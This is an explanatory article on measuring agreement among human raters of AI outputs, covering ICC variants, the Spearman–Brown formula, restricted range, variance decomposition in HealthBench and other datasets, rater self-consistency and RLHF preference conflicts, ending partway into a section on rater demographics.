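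Analysts estimate the variances from mean squares, which measure how much the replies' averages vary, how much the workers' averages vary, and how much variation remains. With five workers, the mean square for replies should be about 5 × 0.30 + 0.50 = 2.00, and the residual mean square about 0.50. By the formulas in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, the item variance is the difference between these mean squares divided by the number of raters, or (2.00 − 0.50) / 5 = 0.30. If the replies' averages vary no more than the residual variation alone would produce, this estimate is zero or negative, and some programs then report zero.

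### When all the systems are good

Now suppose the company improves its chatbot. The worst replies disappear, and the item variance falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The workers, instructions and scale don't change, and the rater and residual variances still add up to 0.70. ICC(2,1) falls to 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125, although the workers judge no worse. The typical error in one worker's score is still 0.84 points, the square root of 0.70. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

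The lower ICC is still informative because it shows that the new replies are harder to rank. If all components of the scores are normally distributed, a worker who scores two random replies ranks them correctly 71% of the time in the old batch and 63% in the new one. The ICC is therefore the right measure for ranking replies, while the typical error, which hasn't changed, is the one to use for judging whether a reply is above 5 on the scale.

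Restricted range is a persistent problem in AI evaluation because developers usually want to compare the best systems, which are all good on some qualities. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used language models to score chatbots' emotional support on several 10-point scales. The leading chatbots averaged 9.60 for safety, and the scores had a reliability of 0.60 (G-coefficient, a relative of the ICC). For advice restraint (knowing when not to give advice), the leading chatbots averaged 8.28 and reliability was 0.95.

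Huang and colleagues attribute the low reliability for safety to scores being close to the top of the scale. When nearly every chatbot scores between 9 and 10, even small inconsistencies in judging are large compared with the differences between chatbots. This explanation is plausible because the same judging procedure worked well for advice restraint, although the judges could also be worse at judging safety.

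*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* reports a more extreme case with human raters. Krippendorff's alpha for the recognition scores was 0.84 for one chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and slightly negative for four others, even though the raters agreed more about those four than about any other chatbot. The four stayed at the lowest stage of the scale throughout. Alpha, like kappa, falls when one label dominates, so here a few stray scores were enough to make it negative.

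Including weak systems among the rated items raises the ICC. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) asked four audiologists to rate simulated consultations without knowing whether an AI system or a human had conducted them. On a 5-point scale, the AI system's 58 consultations averaged 4.30 (SD 0.35), and the 58 human consultations averaged 2.96 (SD 0.68). These figures imply a score variance of about 0.75 across all the consultations and about 0.12 among the AI system's alone. The same four raters would probably look far more reliable on the full set than in a comparison of several AI systems as good as this one.

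For the same reason, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* leaves two "anchor" answers out of its agreement statistics. Graders could separate them so easily that including them would have inflated the figures. In grant review, too, reviewers may be reliable enough across all proposals but produce a reliability estimate of zero for a subset of similar quality, according to *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024), which draws on work by Erosheva and colleagues.

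Restricted range is also an easy excuse for a low ICC, so a claim of it needs evidence. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), members of the public judged replies that offered emotional support. ICC(2,1) was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and only 0.08 for endorsement. When two experts had both marked an instance of endorsement, the majority of lay raters recognised it in only 18 of 30 cases, so they missed many differences that experts could see. The replies may also have differed little in how much they endorsed. Such cases would be easier to judge if papers reported the item and error variances as well as the ICC. If restricted range is the cause, the item variance will be small and the error variance will be no larger than in other batches.

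### How far averaging helps

The Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average follows from the table of ICC forms. Set the total variance of a single score to 1. If its reliability is $r$, the item variance is $r$ and the error variance is $1 - r$. Averaging $k$ scores with independent errors divides only the error variance by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{kr + 1 - r} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

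The formula's result depends on which reliability is used as $r$. Using ICC(2,1) gives ICC(2,k), which counts differences in severity between judges as error. *CoEval* (2026) uses the mean correlation between pairs of judges. Adding a point to all of one judge's scores doesn't change a correlation, so the result ignores differences in severity, as ICC(3,k) does.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, paid 46 contractors to grade how useful documents were for search queries, from 0 to 4. The contractors gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents. Krippendorff's alpha for single grades was 0.571, below Krippendorff's cut-off for even tentative conclusions. But Schmidt and colleagues labelled each document with the mean of at least three grades, and ICC(1,k) for these means was 0.802, "good" on Koo and Li's scale. The ICC was higher because they averaged the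 grades. ICC(1,1), the reliability of a single grade, was 0.572, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives 3 × 0.572 / (1 + 2 × 0.572) = 0.80 for the mean of three.

The gains shrink as the panel grows. If one rater's reliability is 0.30, five raters reach 0.68, ten reach 0.81 and twenty reach 0.90. Solving the formula for $k$ gives the number of raters that a target reliability $R$ requires:

$$k = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

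To reach a reliability of 0.80, the company needs ten workers per reply in its original batch and 28 in the batch with the improved chatbot, where one worker's reliability is 0.125. For 323 items that people rated with and without context, *SCRIBE* reports that an average with a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item without context and 25 to 29 with it. This implies single-rater reliabilities of about 0.39 and 0.25.

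Some scores are so unreliable that averaging them across any affordable panel won't make them reliable. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had 15 experts assess simulated counselling sessions. For empathy, reliability was 0.20 for one expert and 0.79 for an average of 15. For how well the counsellor softened a client's arguments against change, it was 0.03 for one expert and 0.30 for an average of 15. The study's own labels are less reliable than the 15-expert figures suggest, because each session's average came from fewer than 15 experts.

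### Film recommendations

Developers often ask outsiders to read a conversation and judge how good it was for the person who took part. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readers agree. They sampled 200 dialogues from ReDial, a dataset of more than 10,000 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. They asked 124 crowd workers to judge the dialogues from the point of view of the person looking for a film.

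Each worker scored ten dialogues on 18 dimensions, from accuracy and novelty to rapport, using a 5-point agreement scale. Nine were drawn at random from the 200, and one was deliberately poor, as a check. Müller and colleagues removed seven workers who failed this or other checks, such as instructions to tick a particular answer. The other 117 supplied 1,053 sets of scores, or about five per dialogue.

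The main analysis used a model with separate terms for dialogues and workers, like the model for the company's scores. The table gives results for six of the 18 dimensions.

| Dimension | One worker | Average of about five | Ordinal alpha | ICC(1) from a one-way model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
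| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

A single worker's reliability ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging workers' ratings raised reliability to 0.41 for humanness and 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. On Koo and Li's scale, the reliability of the averaged ratings was "moderate" for 15 dimensions and "poor" for three: humanness, rapport and whether the interaction was adequate. Given the single-worker figures, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take ten workers per dialogue for accuracy and 30 for humanness.

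Müller and colleagues conclude that outsiders can judge practical qualities such as accuracy fairly consistently once researchers average their scores, but struggle with social ones. For humanness, restricted range could be part of the explanation. Both speakers in every ReDial dialogue were human, so the recommenders may have differed little in how human they seemed. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they applied a questionnaire about conversational systems to conversations between people. The ICC is a ratio of variances, so it can be low because raters struggle to judge a quality or because the dialogues differ little in it. The same workers might well produce a much higher ICC for humanness if the test mixed human recommenders with clumsy automated ones.

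The better figures also call for caution. Workers who rated a dialogue highly for satisfaction also tended to rate it highly for trust and intention to use the system. Ratings for accuracy, usefulness and ease of use were also closely related to one another. Müller and colleagues interpret this as a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the answers to specific questions. The workers' agreement about accuracy may therefore partly reflect agreement about whether the conversation went well.

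### Can strict raters produce an ICC of zero?

Müller and colleagues also fitted a one-way model, which has a term for dialogues but none for workers. Its ICC(1) was zero for 17 of the 18 dimensions. They attribute this to some workers being consistently stricter than others, which hides the differences between dialogues unless the model has a term for workers.

The formulas don't support that explanation. Müller and colleagues calculate single-worker reliability from the fuller model as the dialogue variance divided by the sum of the dialogue, rater and residual variances. This is ICC(2,1), which includes severity in the denominator. The one-way model combines the rater and residual variances into one term, but if workers are drawn at random for each dialogue, that term equals their sum. Both models therefore estimate the same ratio, so any reduction from severity should appear in both.

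The two results match only for transparency, where both models give 0.22 for one worker and 0.60 for the average. Müller and colleagues attribute the match to negligible differences in severity on that dimension. With random assignment, however, the results should match no matter how much severity varies.

Each worker scored nine of the 200 dialogues, so the workers overlapped between dialogues, but this can't account for a gap between 0.30 and zero. If the same five workers had scored all 200 dialogues, differences in severity would lower the one-way estimate, because a strict worker would add to the variation within every dialogue but not to the variation between dialogues. Even if severity made up all of the remaining 70% of the variance, the one-way formula would still give about 0.19 for accuracy. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Müller and colleagues calculated that the study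 had an 80% chance of detecting an ICC as low as about 0.06.

Krippendorff's alpha gives another reason to doubt the ICCs of zero. Like ICC(1), it has no term for raters, so a strict worker's low scores count as disagreement. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, alpha and ICC(1,1) were almost identical, at 0.571 and 0.572, but in the film study, alpha for accuracy was 0.28 and ICC(1) was zero. Ordinal alpha also counts severity as disagreement, although Müller and colleagues argue that it discounts severity because it depends on order. It places all the workers' scores in one common order, so a worker who gives every dialogue a point less than everyone else lowers it.

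A more likely explanation is that the one-way model failed to fit for 17 dimensions, for example because the software stopped at a dialogue variance of zero without finding a better estimate. This inference is based on the formulas and published figures, not on a new analysis of the data. If it is right, the film study's single-worker reliabilities are the values from 0.12 to 0.30, and the zeros give no information about how severe the workers were. Müller and colleagues have released their ratings and code, so another researcher could check by refitting the one-way model.

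## Does disagreement come from the item, the rater or the pairing of the two?

The item, the rater and the pairing of the two all contribute to disagreement, but in very different amounts. Some items divide almost any group of raters. Differences in how strict raters are overall matter less than one might expect, at least among the physicians in the largest study below. The largest share is usually the variation left after accounting for items and overall strictness, which combines raters' settled views of particular items with their inconsistency from one occasion to the next. Few studies can separate these two because few ask raters to judge the same item twice.

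If the chatbot company's workers disagree about the fasting reply because they don't know who asked the question, the company can show them more of the conversation. That won't help if two workers have firm, opposing views on fasting, and workers who click at random are a separate problem. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) draw on 132 publications and ten interviews to distinguish five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. They argue that problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different changes to the labelling process.

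### Five parts of a label

The model for the company's harm scores had a term for the reply, a term for the worker's severity and a residual. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use a more detailed model. If rater $j$ labels item $i$ on occasion $t$, the label depends on five things:

$$y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_i + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_i,\ \rho_j,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

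The function $f$ turns these quantities into a choice among the available labels.

| Part | What it is | Example with the fasting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Shared truth, $\mu_i$ | The answer that is correct for everyone, if there is one | Whether the advice would hurt the person who asked |
| Item difficulty, $\beta_i$ | Whatever makes the item hard for any rater | The user never mentioned their health |
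| Rater tendency, $\rho_j$ | A lasting habit that affects all of a rater's labels | A worker clicks "harmful" whenever in doubt |
| The rater's own reading, $\delta_{ij}$ | A stable view of this particular item | A worker who once had an eating disorder objects to any advice on long fasts |
| Occasion noise, $\sigma_{ijt}$ | Passing influences | A worker skims the reply at the end of a long session |

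The rater-by-item interaction represents a rater's own reading of an item. Chew and colleagues leave it out for tasks with one right answer, such as recognising digits, so any departure from the shared truth is an error. They keep it for tasks such as judging offensiveness, which gives each rater a personal truth, $\mu_i + \delta_{ij}$. Researchers call differences between personal truths human label variation, meaning variation that reflects defensible readings rather than mistakes. Raters can still make errors by their own standards. In one of Chew and colleagues' examples, two people both consider sarcasm offensive, but one regularly misses it.

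The five parts can't all be identified from labels alone. The shared truth and the difficulty both belong to the item, so if every worker misjudges the honey reply, their labels don't show whether it is a hard item or a harmless one. A single round of labels also can't separate the rater's own reading from occasion noise, so the residual in the harm scores contained both.

### Why difficulty and skill don't simply add up

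Even without personal readings, one can't always divide errors into an item's share and a rater's share. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label depends on the rater's ability, $\alpha$, multiplied by the item's ease, $\eta$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\eta}}$$

The product of the rater's ability and the item's ease, $\alpha\eta$, is the log-odds of a correct label. When it is zero, the rater has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose one rater has an ability of 2 and another 0.5, and both label an easy reply (ease 2) and a hard one (ease 0.5).

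| | Skilled worker is right | Weaker worker is right | They agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reply | 98% | 73% | 72% |
| Hard reply | 73% | 56% | 53% |

Going from the easy reply to the hard one lowers the skilled worker's log-odds by 3, from 4 to 1, but the weaker worker's by only 0.75, from 1 to 0.25. The effect of difficulty therefore depends on who is labelling. On the hard reply, the two agree only slightly more often than they would by flipping coins, although one is considerably better than the other.

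A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues illustrates why it helps to estimate item difficulty as well as labeller ability when combining labels. All the simulated labellers were always right about easy images. On hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad labellers 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the images wrong, an older method that estimates only ability got 8.4% wrong, and GLAD, which estimates both, got 4.5% wrong. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but the bad labellers would then almost never outvote the good ones, so the ratio must be the reverse.) Bad labellers were right 77% of the time averaged over easy and hard images, so a method that uses only this average gives them far too much influence on the hard images, where they are nearly guessing.

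GLAD also did better than majority vote on real labels. Twenty crowd workers judged whether 160 photographs showed a smile of enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes that a social smile does not. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.12% of the photographs, compared with 71.88% for majority vote.

But GLAD assumes that every item has one true label. If a worker tends to give the opposite of the inferred label, GLAD assigns them negative ability and reverses their votes. This makes sense when a worker has mixed up the two kinds of smile. On the fasting reply, GLAD could not distinguish a worker with a carefully considered minority view from a careless one, because it has no term for how each worker interprets an item.

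### Four raters and their second thoughts

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked raters to review their own labels to separate mistakes from defensible readings. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four raters labelled 500 items and wrote an explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, they read everyone's explanations without names and judged whether each made sense.

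Raters upheld 88.57% of their own explanations. In one item, a text says newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the raters had to decide whether it follows that the inserts can cost as much as $5. One rater chose "contradiction" and later rejected their own explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count this label as an error because they treat the original rater's second judgement as decisive.

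Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 without the labels that raters had rejected as their own mistakes, and to 0.69 with only the labels that most of the other raters accepted. Some of this rise was almost inevitable, since the labels that people find unconvincing are often the ones that differ from the rest. The raters had also just read one another's arguments, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake.

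Chew and colleagues tested their model on these data using two definitions of error. When error meant disagreeing with the consensus, the standard deviations were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for "trials". These are on the log-odds scale, so an item one standard deviation harder than average roughly doubles the odds of an error, while a rater one standard deviation more error-prone than average raises them by about a third. When error meant rejecting one's own earlier label, the standard deviation was 1.19 for raters and only 0.05 for items.

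Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement on this task reflects stable differences between raters more than shared difficulty. I think the evidence for this is weak, because they define an error as a label that its own rater later rejects. Rejecting one's own label is a sign of self-criticism or second thoughts rather than disagreement with other raters. If two raters disagreed about all 500 items but each upheld their own labels, there would be no errors under this definition.

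Chew and colleagues' analysis of who accepted whose explanations is more relevant. The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for particular pairings of judge and author, and 0.02 for authors. By their rule, a task with personal truths should have much more variance for authors and pairings than for items, but here it has much less. The pairing variance also reflects how readily a judge accepts a particular author's reasoning in general, including the judge's own, rather than how a person views a particular item. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that such a pattern could come from shared training or a shared shortcut.

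With only four raters, every estimate of how much people differ is imprecise. With an estimate of 1.19, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation among raters in general would run from about 0.7 to 4.4, even if we knew these four people's tendencies exactly.

The figure of 0.22 for trials isn't evidence of occasion noise either, because nobody labelled the items again. Chew and colleagues use "trials" to mean two ways of scoring the same label. The first checks whether the label matches the consensus, and the second also considers whether its explanation makes sense.

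Their measure of ambiguity has a similar problem. Labels on ambiguous items had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but an item counted as ambiguous if raters had accepted more than one label for it. Since only one label can be the consensus, such an item will nearly always have some labels that depart from it. The measure is therefore partly a record of disagreement, though ambiguity may well cause disagreement too.

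Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, avoids this circularity by measuring a property of the text itself. Words such as "not", "every" and "most" change which conclusions follow from a sentence, so raters might be expected to disagree more when they appear. Choi examined 3,113 inference items, each labelled by 100 people, from the same collection as VariErr's items. Such features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. In one item without any such word, raters judged whether "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful" follows from a statement that they can be very helpful. They split 25, 49 and 26 across the three labels.

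The items in that collection had already divided an earlier group of raters, so there is less variation in disagreement to explain. Still, these results suggest that an item's wording poorly predicts how much people will disagree about it.

### What physicians disagree about

A much larger dataset comes from HealthBench, a test of how well AI systems answer health questions. Physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria, such as whether a reply asks for information it needs. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply to one prompt, judged against one of 34 criteria. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians judged the reply.

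Differences in how readily physicians said "met" accounted for 2.4% of the variance in labels, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual variance. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians can't be the main cause of the disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas explain these shares with terms from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is variation in how severely people judge. Pattern noise comes from people responding differently to particular cases, and occasion noise from one person judging differently at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the physicians' 2.4% as level noise and the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise.

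Treating the whole residual as noise overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the reply being graded. Suppose a criterion asks whether a reply sends the user to emergency care when necessary. One reply tells a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and another tells him to lie down. Two physicians both say that the first reply meets the criterion and the second does not. They agree, but neither the physician term nor the criterion term can explain why the two replies got different labels. That difference therefore ends up in the residual, along with real disagreements.

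The published rates make it possible to estimate how much the physicians share. They said "met" 77% of the time. Two labels drawn at random would therefore differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time, while the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. As with Krippendorff's alpha, agreement above chance is one minus the ratio of these:

$$\kappa \approx 1 - \frac{0.225}{0.354} = 0.36$$

The 22.5% figure includes any split as a disagreement, even among four or five physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas also estimate that about 22.0% of pairs disagree, which gives a kappa of 0.38. A kappa near 0.37 is therefore a reasonable estimate.

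For yes-or-no labels, this is also roughly the share of variance that two physicians judging the same case have in common. The criterion accounts for about 16 percentage points of that share, so the other 21 must come from how physicians in general see the case.

| Source of variance | Published model | With the estimate for cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's general strictness | 2.4% | about 2% |
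| Criterion | 15.8% | about 16% |
| Physicians' shared view of the case | in the residual | about 21% |
| Everything else | 81.8% | about 61% |

About a quarter of the published residual is therefore agreement. The remaining 61% is still by far the largest share and includes both settled differences of opinion and inconsistency.

Another result suggests that some differences between physicians are stable. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applies each criterion, the criterion's share of the variance halved, while the residual stayed the same. This implies that about 8% of the variance comes from physicians reading particular criteria in their own ways. If so, the shared view of cases must account for more of the variance than the table shows, and "everything else" would be closer to 53%.

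### Borderline replies and missing information

Disagreement in HealthBench was highest for replies of middling quality and lowest for those that nearly everyone passed. This is partly because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of physicians who said "met", so two physicians who disagree automatically produce a middling score. When they left each case out of its own quality score, quality explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement instead of 8.3%. The smaller figure suggests a real effect, though replies to the same prompt still share some labels.

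Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately agreed on whether the prompt involved uncertainty, and of what kind. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was unclear, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, which makes the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty was a medical question that more information would not settle, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

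The physicians were judging whether a reply met a criterion, not diagnosing a patient. Two physicians may both be unsure whether a treatment works and still agree that a reply expresses that uncertainty. Criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest disagreement rate of any group, at 19.2%, while those about asking for more context had the highest, at 30.0%.

That difference between criteria may also partly explain the result for missing information, because prompts with missing information may more often come with criteria about asking for context, which physicians find harder to apply. Adding the missing details to a random subset of these prompts would be a better test. The kind of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying more context would probably reduce disagreement but leave most of it. A model that used features such as length and wording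 was also poor at predicting disagreement. Given one case that had divided physicians and one that hadn't, it correctly picked the one that had 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Asking the same person twice

Separating settled views from occasion noise requires the same raters to judge the same items twice. In the company's harm scores, the item variance was 0.30, the rater variance 0.20 and the residual 0.50. If the five workers score all 100 replies again two weeks later, after forgetting their first scores, everything stable about a worker and a reply will affect both rounds. The correlation between the first and second scores, across all the workers, will therefore be 0.50 (the item and rater variances combined) plus the variance of the workers' settled views of particular replies.

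If that correlation is 0.80, settled views account for 0.30 of the variance and occasion noise for 0.20. If it is 0.55, settled views account for only 0.05 and occasion noise for 0.45. In both cases, the first round gives an ICC of 0.30 for one worker. Adding workers to that round would measure the residual more precisely but couldn't separate settled views from occasion noise.

HealthBench has no such repeats, so its 61% residual can't be divided either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas use this result to suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of HealthBench's residual. But borderline biopsies are among the hardest cases in pathology, so this estimate is little more than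 a guess.

Researchers who build language datasets rarely ask the same rater to label an item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. They then had sixteen crowd workers label 50 items from each of four tasks twice, two weeks apart. The tasks were offensive language detection, sentiment classification, natural language inference and an anaphora task, which meant deciding whether an expression refers to something.

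Different workers gave an item the same label 66.7% of the time, and the same worker gave it the same label in both rounds 74.2% of the time.

These two rates can be compared directly. Suppose worker A would call the fasting reply harmful 80% of the time and worker B 40%. Worker A's labels from two occasions would differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and worker B's 48%, for an average of 40%. A label from A and a label from B would differ 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. The extra 16 percentage points are the square of the difference between 0.8 and 0.4, and come from the workers' settled difference of opinion. The other 40 come from each worker's own inconsistency. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for *Consistency is Key*.

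| Task | Disagreement with others | Disagreement with oneself | Self-disagreement as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Inference | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 77% |

By this estimate, workers' inconsistency with themselves was enough to explain about three quarters of the disagreement between them. Stable differences between workers contributed most to disagreement on inference, which many researchers regard as fairly objective, and less to disagreement on offensive language.

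The estimate comes from only 16 workers, some of whom may not have paid attention, and all the items had divided earlier raters. Real changes of opinion over the two weeks would also count as inconsistency. Still, the estimate is a serious problem for the assumption that disagreement about offensive language mostly reflects different values.

Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to classify individual items. An item should be subjective if people disagree with one another but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they also disagree with themselves. To test this, two researchers read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and a third helped to settle their differences. The researchers' labels had no detectable relationship with the workers' agreement. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, scoring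 between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The scheme may still be sound, since a test against such unreliable labels couldn't have confirmed it. But reading an item is evidently not a good way to find out why people disagree about it.

### When people are more consistent

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI-written responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.606 for similarity of form, 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When raters saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This suggests that they had stable but different ideas of what counts as similar meaning. However, one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and raters who mostly use the middle of the scale would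 often stay within it by chance.

The choice of texts for a retest can also distort its results. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. Their apparent convergence on a shared view may partly reflect which texts they rated again, because the 250 included some on which their first scores had been more than 50 points apart. Gaps that large are partly due to chance, so the scores would tend to move closer on a second attempt even if neither person's opinion had changed.

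A rater's consistency may also depend on the part of the task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, three times over several months. The expert's agreement with their own earlier work, measured by kappa, was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began and 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the low agreement on labels. Because the study had only one expert, we can't tell from it how common this pattern is.

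Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed both found that people became less consistent as the time between rounds grew. A retest within the same session may mostly measure memory, making raters look more reliable than they are.

### Conflicting scores in preference data

Developers use ratings of AI replies to train language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of these ratings don't express stable preferences. Psychologists and survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they often form a preference only when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by comparing each person's scores on similar prompts. They counted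 two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) had conflicting scores. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 similar pairs (36%) did.

However, similar prompts may still differ in ways that justify different scores. This is a particular problem in PluriHarms, where the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differed enough that one prompt should have scored as more harmful. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of comparisons.

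Even those pairs are open to dispute. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would see the same danger in both, but a layperson might misread the second as a question about efficiency, and might well do so every time they rated it.

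The best evidence comes from PRISM, in which some people rated exactly the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases with conflicting scores, which differed by 35 points on average. One person scored a chatbot's standard response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Different wording can't explain these conflicts. But the 44 cases were selected because their scores conflicted, so they show that such conflicts happen but not how often.

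Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, mostly because the content was too trivial. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These explanations are plausible, but haste or a slip of the mouse could have produced the same scores.

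In PluriHarms, more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because a rater who gives every dangerous-sounding prompt 100 will look more consistent than one who uses the middle of the scale, where scores have more room to vary. Consistent raters may also have misunderstood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could pass every retest while rating something other than what the developer intended.

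## How far does a rater's background explain the labels?

Groups of raters often differ on average in what they call harmful or offensive. But race, gender, age and education usually explain only a small part of the disagreement between individuals. Beliefs closely related to the task can explain much more. Small group differences can still change a dataset's labels, because a majority vote tends to cancel individual differences in judgment but not a tendency that a whole group shares.

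### Three claims that are easily confused

Saying that a rater's background matters can mean that groups differ on average, that group membership explains much of the variance in labels, or that knowing a rater's group helps predict their label. The first can be true when the other two are false.

Suppose the chatbot company asks 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people over 40 whether the fasting reply is harmful, and 65% of the younger group and 55% of the older group say yes. Chance would very rarely produce a ten-point gap in samples this large. Overall, 60% say "harmful", so if that label is coded as 1 and the other as 0, the variance of the labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.05, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, or about 1% of the total. The other 99% is disagreement among people in the same age group. Knowing a rater's age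 also doesn't help the company guess their label, because the best guess for both groups is "harmful", which is right 60% of the time overall.

Comparing agreement within groups with agreement across them is another way to measure how much group membership explains, and it gives the same result. Two people from the same age group disagree 47.5% of the time on average, and two people from different groups disagree 48.5% of the time. The extra percentage point is again the square of the gap between the groups, 0.10².

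Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people would label a comment "harmful". Age explains only 1% of the variance in labels, and knowing a person's age improves the accuracy of a guess about their label only from 50% to 55%. But a majority of 101 younger people would choose "harmful" about 84% of the time, compared with 16% for 101 older people.

### Chatbot safety

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset for studying how different groups judge the safety of chatbots. The researchers had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104: 25 white, 23 Black,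 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

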